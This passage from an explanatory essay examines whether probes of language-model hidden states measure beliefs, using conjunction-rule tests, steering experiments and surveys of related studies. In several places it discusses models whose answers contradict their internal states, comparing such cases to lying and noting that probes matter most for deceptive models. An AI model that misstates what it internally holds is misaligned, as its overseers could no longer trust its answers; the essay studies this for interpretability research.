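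Each profile comes with four statements: A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". The model reads each statement in a separate run, after the same description, and the probe scores it at the final full stop. These four scores are enough to calculate the excess and check the additive identity. The scores should be consistent with each other even though they come from separate runs. Matta and colleagues make a similar argument about separate prompts, which produce separate estimates of quantities that still belong to one set of probabilities.

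#### Changing the added part

The most informative comparison keeps A fixed and varies the statement added after "and". Some added statements should fit the description and others should be unrelated to it, and each group should include both likely and very unlikely ones. The table gives the expected change in score when each one is added to "Tomasz drives a long-haul truck", averaged over many wordings.

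| Added part | If the score follows fit or support | If the probe averages the parts | If there is only equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a birdwatching club (fits, likely) | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Has discovered a new species of bird (fits, very unlikely) | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Owns an umbrella (unrelated, almost certain) | Hardly changes | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Owns a lighthouse (unrelated, very unlikely) | Hardly changes or falls | Falls | Falls |

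The fit and averaging accounts predict different results for the new species and for the umbrella, so these two additions can distinguish between them. The umbrella also controls for length. Tomasz almost certainly owns one, so adding it makes the sentence longer without making it much less probable. If all four additions change the score by about the same amount, the probe is probably responding to the added length or to the word "and".

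In this table, a probe that mainly tracks the second part would produce the same pattern as averaging. Swapping the parts distinguishes the two, because a plain average doesn't depend on their order. If "Tomasz owns an umbrella and drives a long-haul truck" scores as low as the truck statement alone, while the reverse order scores much higher, the probe's score depends mostly on whichever part comes last.

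#### Wordings and layers

Each statement needs several wordings, such as "Tomasz is a long-haul truck driver" and "Tomasz drives trucks over long distances for a living". The spread in their logits shows how large a difference wording alone can produce. Suppose the logits for different wordings of a sentence have a standard deviation of 0.8. With one wording of each sentence, the difference between two sentences then has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.1. Averaging over ten wordings of each reduces it to about 0.36. An average excess of 1.75 logits would then be easy to distinguish from this noise, but an excess of 0.3 would not.

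Costello and Watts point out that averaging removes violations more slowly when the conjunction is nearly as probable as its part. The noise account therefore predicts that, as the experimenter adds wordings, violations will continue for the umbrella items but become rarer for the birdwatching club items. If violations become more frequent for the club items instead, noise was hiding a systematic error.

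The experimenter should choose one layer in advance and report the others alongside it, because picking the layer with the fewest violations would make almost any probe look more coherent than it is. Dies and colleagues chose the layer whose calibrated scores best predicted the labels of a separate set of statements. The results across layers could also help test whether the model mixes the parts first and computes the conjunction later. If it does, the excess should be large in the early middle layers and shrink towards the later ones.

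#### Training with and without conjunctions

One probe should be trained only on simple statements and their negations, and another on conjunctions as well. If only the first violates the conjunction rule on new profiles, the hidden states contain enough information to order the statements correctly, and the first probe was using the wrong direction. If both violate it, the information may be missing from that layer or unavailable to a linear probe.

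The training conjunctions need careful balancing. If each part is true half the time, only a quarter of the conjunctions are true, so the second probe could learn to give low scores to any sentence with "and" in it. It would then obey the rule without combining the parts. With the method that Marks and Tegmark used for their test set, half of the conjunctions are true, and the word "and" carries no information about truth. Even on this set, a probe that detected only whether the second part was true would classify 79 percent of the conjunctions correctly.

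Training the probe might also add a pattern that the model doesn't have. The random-weights check that Bao and colleagues used would help test for this. Another useful comparison would be a simple classifier that uses only the words of each sentence. If its scores break the conjunction rule on the same profiles as the probe's, the wording alone could explain the violations.

#### The model's own answers

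The experimenter also records the model's stated probability and token probability for each statement, then compares the excess in these answers with the excess in the probe scores for each profile. A strong correlation would suggest the two have a common source. If only the probe scores break the rule, later layers may correct the order before the model answers, or the answer may depend on information that the probe doesn't use.

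Laubrock found that, on true and false statements with and without negation, probes identified the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models (models trained only to predict text) did not use that information in their answers. Further training as an assistant corrected the answers. By the middle layers, this correction depended on hidden states at positions after the statement and no longer on those of the statement itself. A test of conjunctions should therefore include both base models and their assistant versions, and probe both the end of the statement and the last token before the answer.

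#### Steering

Finally, steering can test whether the model uses the direction the probe found. Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the model's answers moved towards those it gives for true statements. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In Llama-2-13B, a direction based on average hidden states had an effect of 0.85, and one from an ordinary trained probe had an effect of 0.33, although the two classified the statements about equally well. Since accuracy does not reliably show which direction the model uses, the experimenter should steer with both directions.

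The effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. A direction that separated likely from unlikely text had an effect of 0.70 in the same model, even though it often classified statements badly. Comparing the truth direction with the likelihood direction, and with a random direction of the same length, would show how much of the effect is specific to truth.

With conjunctions, the experimenter can steer one part separately. In "Tomasz belongs to a birdwatching club and drives a long-haul truck", the hidden state at "club" contains nothing about trucks, because the truck comes later. The experimenter pushes that state towards "true" and then asks the model how probable the whole sentence is. Suppose the push raises the logit for the club from 1.5 to 4, which makes it almost certain. If the parts are independent, a coherent answer would rise only from about 0.10 to 0.12, because Tomasz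 is still unlikely to drive a truck. If the model averages the logits of the two parts, its answer would rise from 0.44 to 0.73.

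## Does a probe that breaks the conjunction rule fail to show beliefs?

A probe that breaks the conjunction rule may still be measuring a model's beliefs correctly. Suppose it scores "Tomasz drives a long-haul truck" at 0.12 and the same statement with birdwatching added at 0.44. The model may really be more confident of the longer statement, because credences can break the conjunction rule. This differs from a kitchen scale that shows 400 grams for a bowl and 380 grams for the same bowl with an apple in it. The scale must be faulty, because adding an apple can't make a bowl lighter.

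As Matta and colleagues point out, a violation shows only that at least one of two hypotheses is false: that the model has coherent credences, and that the readout reports them faithfully. We can't tell which from the violation alone. The conjunction rule only concerns which number is higher, so a probe is faithful enough here if it ranks statements in the same order as the model's credences do. The model may also have no credences at all, in which case the first hypothesis is false.

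How much a violation counts against the probe depends on how coherent we expected the model to be. Suppose we are 60 percent sure in advance that the probe is faithful, treat the two hypotheses as independent, and assume for simplicity that a violation is certain unless both are true. If c is the probability we gave in advance to the model being coherent, Bayes' theorem gives

P(faithful, given a violation) = 0.6 × (1 − c)/(1 − 0.6c)

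| Probability in advance that the model is coherent | Probability that the probe is faithful, after a violation |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 |

A violation is strong evidence against the probe if we were already nearly sure that the model is coherent. It is only weak evidence if we expected incoherence, as we would from a person judging Linda. Models' answers leave it uncertain whether they are coherent. GPT-5's probabilities for the four joint election results added up almost perfectly, yet nearly a fifth of its conjunctions broke the rule.

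### The model or the probe?

The simplest way to look for a fault in a readout is to reword the sentence. A credence concerns what a sentence means, so a faithful readout should barely change when the wording does. Matta and colleagues therefore blame the model's beliefs if a readout is stable under rewording and still breaks the laws of probability. Their most informative readout, the share of sampled answers, isn't stable in this way, since it moved by 0.163 on average between two wordings of a question. Their rule therefore doesn't justify blaming the model alone, although they describe the violations as the model's failures.

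Passing the rewording test doesn't prove much either. A readout that gives 0.99 to every statement never changes with the wording. A readout of how well a statement fits Tomasz would hardly change, since "drives a truck" and "is a truck driver" fit him equally badly. A readout that does change may still be accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein treat giving the same credence to sentences with the same meaning as part of coherence, so a perfect probe could fail the test if the model's beliefs were incoherent.

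Experimenters can also compare the probe score with the model's stated probability and token probability. If all three are higher for the conjunction than for one of its conjuncts, a fault peculiar to the probe is less likely, but the three readouts could still share a fault. People favoured the feminist bank teller in rankings, ratings and bets, and psychologists still disagree about whether people's underlying probabilities are incoherent.

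Steering tests whether the model uses what the probe measures. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. An experimenter pushes the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief.

Steering tests are harder to interpret for beliefs than for grammar. If an experimenter changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". But a belief affects behaviour only in combination with goals, so an honest model and a deceptive one could share a belief and give opposite answers. Steering also can't separate credence from everything else a model might use. If the model relies on how well a statement fits the description, steering along a "fit" direction will change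 its answers too.

### When probes and answers disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of disagreements between a model's answers and probes of its hidden states. It used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are now very old. In one example, a model gave a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe favoured "no". Earlier researchers had compared such cases to lying, and Liu and colleagues wanted to know how often that comparison was apt.

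They tested general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and short factual claims (CREAK). They also combined the two readouts in a weighted average and chose the weight using 500 separate examples.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy of answers | Accuracy of probe | Accuracy of weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | No gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
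| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | No gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe was always more accurate than the model's answers, but only on CREAK was it common to find cases that looked like lying, where the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong. More often, the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was unsure, which Liu and colleagues call confabulation. In other cases, the probe did better on some questions and the answers did better on others, which they call heterogeneity.

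The probe's lead came largely from better calibration. It also had an advantage because it was trained on many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its own answers became more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but remained 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. They also used only one prompt for each set of questions and suspect that better prompts would change the results, especially on CREAK.

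The proportions may be very different in current models. But whatever the age of the model, if a weighted average of two readouts beats both, neither readout contains all the model's relevant information. So if the probe obeys the conjunction rule and the model's answers break it, or the reverse, we can't assume that the one that obeys the rule shows the real belief.

### Four criteria for a belief

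Since no single test settles the matter, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating something inside a model as a belief:

- Accuracy. The readout should be mostly right about things the model ought to know. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and a state that is usually wrong can't do that.
- Coherence. The readout should obey the laws of probability. It should also cover logical combinations, so a method that works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should work on the two joined by "and".
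- Uniformity. The same method should work across subjects. A direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail.
- Use. The model should rely on the state when it produces text, in the way that one relies on a belief.

They give three reasons for requiring coherence. First, most accounts of rational belief require credences to satisfy the probability axioms, and a state that explains a model's success should come close to the best account of rational belief. Second, if a readout assigns a high credence to Paris being in France, we want to infer a low credence that it isn't, and we can't do that with an incoherent readout. Third, coherence lets us treat the model as having one view of the world. If a probe classified "seven is larger than two" as true and "two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false, we couldn't say what the model believed about the two numbers.

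All four criteria come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect models to be perfectly coherent, since people aren't either, but people are coherent enough that it is useful to describe them as having beliefs. A conjunction violation is therefore evidence against calling a state a belief, but it isn't decisive, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't specify how much incoherence would be.

Donald Davidson and David Lewis were stricter. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, both made coherence a condition for attributing any beliefs at all. Davidson thought isolated "beliefs" that didn't fit together would not be beliefs, but he asked only for a largely coherent system, which leaves room for some mistakes. Lewis's view leaves even more room for the Linda error. He thought an interpreter should attribute to someone even the errors that we would have made with the same evidence and training.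 Most people choose the feminist bank teller, and language models learn from what people write, so Lewis would let us attribute this kind of error to a model.

Both philosophers would find some violations much more damaging than others. An interpreter of an unknown language starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, before moving on to subjects like monetary policy. Similarly, scoring "Paris is in France and Paris is in Spain" above "Paris is in Spain" would count against a probe more than failing on the Linda problem. We could not attribute the error to a natural human mistake on the model's part, and we would have little reason to think the probe had found beliefs about Paris.

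### Do norms of coherence apply to language models?

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) separates the question of whether a model ought to be coherent from the question of whether it is. It gives the example of a toaster, which doesn't have coherent beliefs but which nobody calls irrational.

Hofweber and colleagues think that a model that has learned only to predict text generally has no beliefs, so norms of coherence don't apply to it. They reason that a belief is supposed to be true, which is why someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant makes a mistake and someone who only imagines it doesn't. The model's states are supposed to predict text well, whether or not they are true. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so a model that predicts it well should reproduce the contradictions.

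Further training can make incoherence a defect, because rewarding a model for truthful answers gives its internal states the function of being true. The argument uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a better score whatever the truth turns out to be.

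In the betting example, Ann's credence was 0.10 for "bank teller" and 0.25 for "feminist bank teller". Suppose she moves both to 0.175.

| What Linda turns out to be | Score for 0.10 and 0.25 | Score for 0.175 and 0.175 |
|---|---|---|
| A feminist bank teller | 1.373 | 1.361 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | 0.873 | 0.711 |
| Not a bank teller | 0.073 | 0.061 |

The new credences are more accurate in every case. Ann could avoid losing money to the bookmaker by refusing to bet, but this argument still applies to her if she wants her credences to be accurate. The guaranteed improvement is only half the square of the excess, which is 0.011 for Ann and 0.00045 for an excess of 0.03. Training that rewards accuracy may therefore do little to remove small violations.

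Hofweber and colleagues also propose defining a language model's credence by extending the token-probability readout to every way of saying yes or no. They deliberately leave coherence out of the definition. On their account, a model that agrees with both a statement and its negation has incoherent credences, and a conjunction violation would likewise be a flaw in the model's credences rather than a sign that it has none. The definition covers only what a model reveals in its answers, so it doesn't work for models that lie, which are the models for which a probe would be most useful.

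Even when a model is trained to be truthful, an experimenter can't easily tell whether a violation occurs because the model is failing to meet the norm or because it has accurately learned incoherent text. To separate these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues used models trained from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. They report that the models' probabilities appear to track how incoherent the text was.

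Rewards for truthfulness also have an acknowledged weakness. People can only reward what they believe to be true, and most people get the Linda problem wrong.

### People break the rule too

People break the conjunction rule and still have beliefs, which is the simplest defence of a model that breaks it. Most of the students who ranked the statements about Linda broke the rule, but that doesn't show they had no beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) make a similar point about incoherence in general, noting that people's answers, like models', depend on how a question is framed and don't obey the probability axioms.

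The defence works even if people's underlying beliefs are coherent. On the noise account, a person can have coherent memories and still give answers that break the conjunction rule. So a readout can break the rule even when the person has perfectly good beliefs, which is all the defence requires.

People's conjunction errors can't show that a particular probe measures beliefs. If a device that measures sweat gave a higher reading for "feminist bank teller" than for "bank teller", its readings would match the error people make when they answer, but we wouldn't conclude that the device reads beliefs.

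A critic can also reply that we have other evidence for human beliefs. People act on their beliefs, so someone who believes that a shop closes at six will hurry at half past five. People can also think about their beliefs and correct them, as when the doctors discussed their answers and were dismayed by them. Hofweber and colleagues add that norms of rationality often push people in the right direction, however irrational they sometimes are. Even if we threw out every answer about Linda, we would still have overwhelming evidence that the participants had beliefs. But a probe score may be the main evidence for the belief it is meant to measure, so we lose more if the score is unreliable.

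This reply overestimates people and underestimates models. When Tversky and Kahneman showed students a correct argument about Linda and an argument from resemblance, most preferred the argument from resemblance. Every model Jhang tested had a smaller average excess when it was given related questions together, and models' decisions often match the probabilities they state. So some of the evidence the critic demands already exists for models.

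That evidence concerns the whole model, however, and experimenters still have to connect it to the probe. The tests that Yamin and colleagues applied to stated probabilities would also work for a probe score. As the score for a diagnosis rises, the model should increasingly choose actions that are worth more if the diagnosis is correct. Experimenters don't need to know in advance what the model values, because they check whether any set of values would fit its choices. A probe that breaks the conjunction rule could still pass, and it would then be measuring something that guides the model's decisions, much as people's imperfect beliefs guide theirs.

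### If the probe measures fit

Perhaps the probe measures how well a statement fits the description. In that case, the higher score for the birdwatching truck driver would be correct, since the added detail makes the statement fit Tomasz better. The researcher would be mistaken to call that score a credence, and the model might have perfectly coherent credences that the probe missed.

The way researchers train probes makes this plausible. As Yamin and colleagues note, the labels come from outside the model, which makes it harder to interpret the scores as the model's own beliefs. Training rewards a probe only for matching those labels, which it may be able to do by measuring fit. Calibration doesn't help, because it uses labels of the same kind. Dies and colleagues describe their own calibrated scores as estimates of how much the hidden states support each label, rather than direct observations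 of a credence.

But the excuse no longer works if the model also uses fit to make decisions. Suppose its stated probabilities follow fit, and it prefers a ticket that pays if Tomasz is a birdwatching truck driver to one that pays if he is a truck driver. Fit would then function as a credence in that model, though a poor one. By the criterion of use, the probe would have found something like an incoherent belief. According to the representativeness account, people likewise use resemblance when they should use probability.

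A model might also go by how well a statement fits the description when it answers questions, but not when it makes decisions. In that case, it may have understood the question differently from how it was meant, like the participant who thought Tversky and Kahneman were only asking for an opinion.

### Coherence without belief

Obeying the conjunction rule doesn't prove that a probe shows beliefs either. For example, a readout that scored each sentence as 1 divided by its number of words would never break the rule, because "A and B" is always longer than A or B alone, but the scores would have nothing to do with what the model believes. Researchers can also train a probe to be coherent, in which case its coherence is weak evidence about the model.

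A more realistic worry is that a probe measures what most people think. If each person in a group accepts "A and B" only when they accept both parts, the share who accept the conjunction can't be larger than the share who accept A. The same holds for degrees of belief, because an average of coherent credences is coherent. So a probe that tracked popular opinion would obey the conjunction rule on any subject where people are consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein list several other properties that coincide with truth on the usual test statements, such as being true and easy to check online.

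The Linda problem may help here because people often break the conjunction rule on it. A probe that tracked popular opinion would probably break the rule on similar new descriptions but obey it on statements about cities and capitals. If a probe obeyed the rule on both without being trained on conjunctions, it would be less likely to be tracking popular opinion.

### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

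Some philosophers think that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if those beliefs and desires predict its actions well enough. On this view, called interpretationism, a belief doesn't have to correspond to any direction in the hidden states, so a probe could fail completely without showing that the model has no beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder turned this idea into a test. They had models judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment will produce the higher result, with 500 cases of each. For each case, a model responded to 16 separate prompts, giving a probability in some responses and a decision in others.

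If the model has a belief about the case, a single credence should explain all 16 responses. Suppose a model has a credence of 25 percent that a patient has kidney disease, and is told in the prompt that missing the disease is r times as bad as an unnecessary test. It should order the test if its credence is above 1/(r + 1). For r = 2, the threshold is 33 percent, so the model shouldn't order the test. For r = 4, 9 and 19, the thresholds are 20, 10 and 5 percent, so it should. If a model ordered the test when the threshold was 33 percent but not when it was 10 percent, no single credence would explain its choices.

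Real responses are noisier than this, so Smolin and Wilder assumed that the chance of a decision rises smoothly with a hidden number z between 0 and 1:

log-odds of the decision = a + b × (log-odds of z), with b above zero

Smolin and Wilder first estimated a and b for each prompt from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. In the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time. The predictions remained accurate for kinds of decision and areas that weren't used to fit the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

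For the best models, a single stated probability achieved more than 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. A researcher who wants to predict a capable model's decisions may therefore learn a lot just by asking it to state a probability.

Smolin and Wilder inferred a belief about one yes-or-no question per case, so they didn't test conjunctions. An experimenter could extend the method by inferring one number for "Tomasz drives a truck" and another for the conjunction, each from its own set of prompts. If the conjunction still had the higher number, a quirk of one prompt probably wouldn't explain it, and the case for incoherent beliefs would be much stronger.

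They also had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If a model reasons about A in one conversation and about "A and B" in another, a higher probability for "A and B" may therefore reflect different beliefs in the two conversations. Probing both statements without any reasoning in between would avoid this.

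A model whose decisions are predictable may still be unable to report what drives them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between options such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4 percent of new ones. But the attribute that a model named as most important had the most weight in the formula only 61 percent of the time. They call this "superficial belief", meaning that the choices follow stable priorities that the model can only partly report. If they are right, some disagreement between readouts is normal even in a model that behaves systematically, and a conflict between a probe and a stated answer needn't mean that either is useless.

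Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that language models have beliefs. A formula can predict a thermostat's behaviour too. But the results do provide evidence that doesn't depend on any probe, and an experimenter can check a probe's scores against it.

### Beliefs that last

Two equally strong beliefs can differ in how secure they are. Dies and colleagues describe a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Their measure of stability builds on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's proposal that confidence in a belief should stay above a threshold when the believer takes into account anything else they don't disbelieve. Leitgeb's condition is all or nothing, whereas Dies and colleagues measure how often confidence stays above the threshold.

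A probe can do well on stability and badly on coherence, or the reverse. Dies and colleagues label "Given x, P" as true only when P is true, so its "true" score shouldn't exceed P's, although an ordinary conditional probability can be higher than the probability of P alone. Suppose the threshold is 0.50. If a probe scores P at 0.90 and "Given x, P" at 0.93 for every x, the belief is perfectly stable, but every pair breaks the rule. If the score instead falls from 0.95 to 0.40 for every x, every pair follows the rule, but the belief is completely unstable. A probe could therefore find lasting beliefs that are slightly incoherent, and those might be more useful for predicting a model's behaviour than coherent scores that fall below the threshold whenever the context changes.

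The strength of a belief only partly explained its stability, typically accounting on its own for between 39 and 47 percent of the variation, depending on the topic. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their strength in different models. Of the correlations between pairs of models, 99 percent were positive, although most were modest. The models may organize their beliefs in similar ways, or the similarity may come from using the same statements and type of probe for every model.

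More stability is also not always better. A model's beliefs should change in response to good evidence, but a false belief that no evidence could change would get a perfect stability score.
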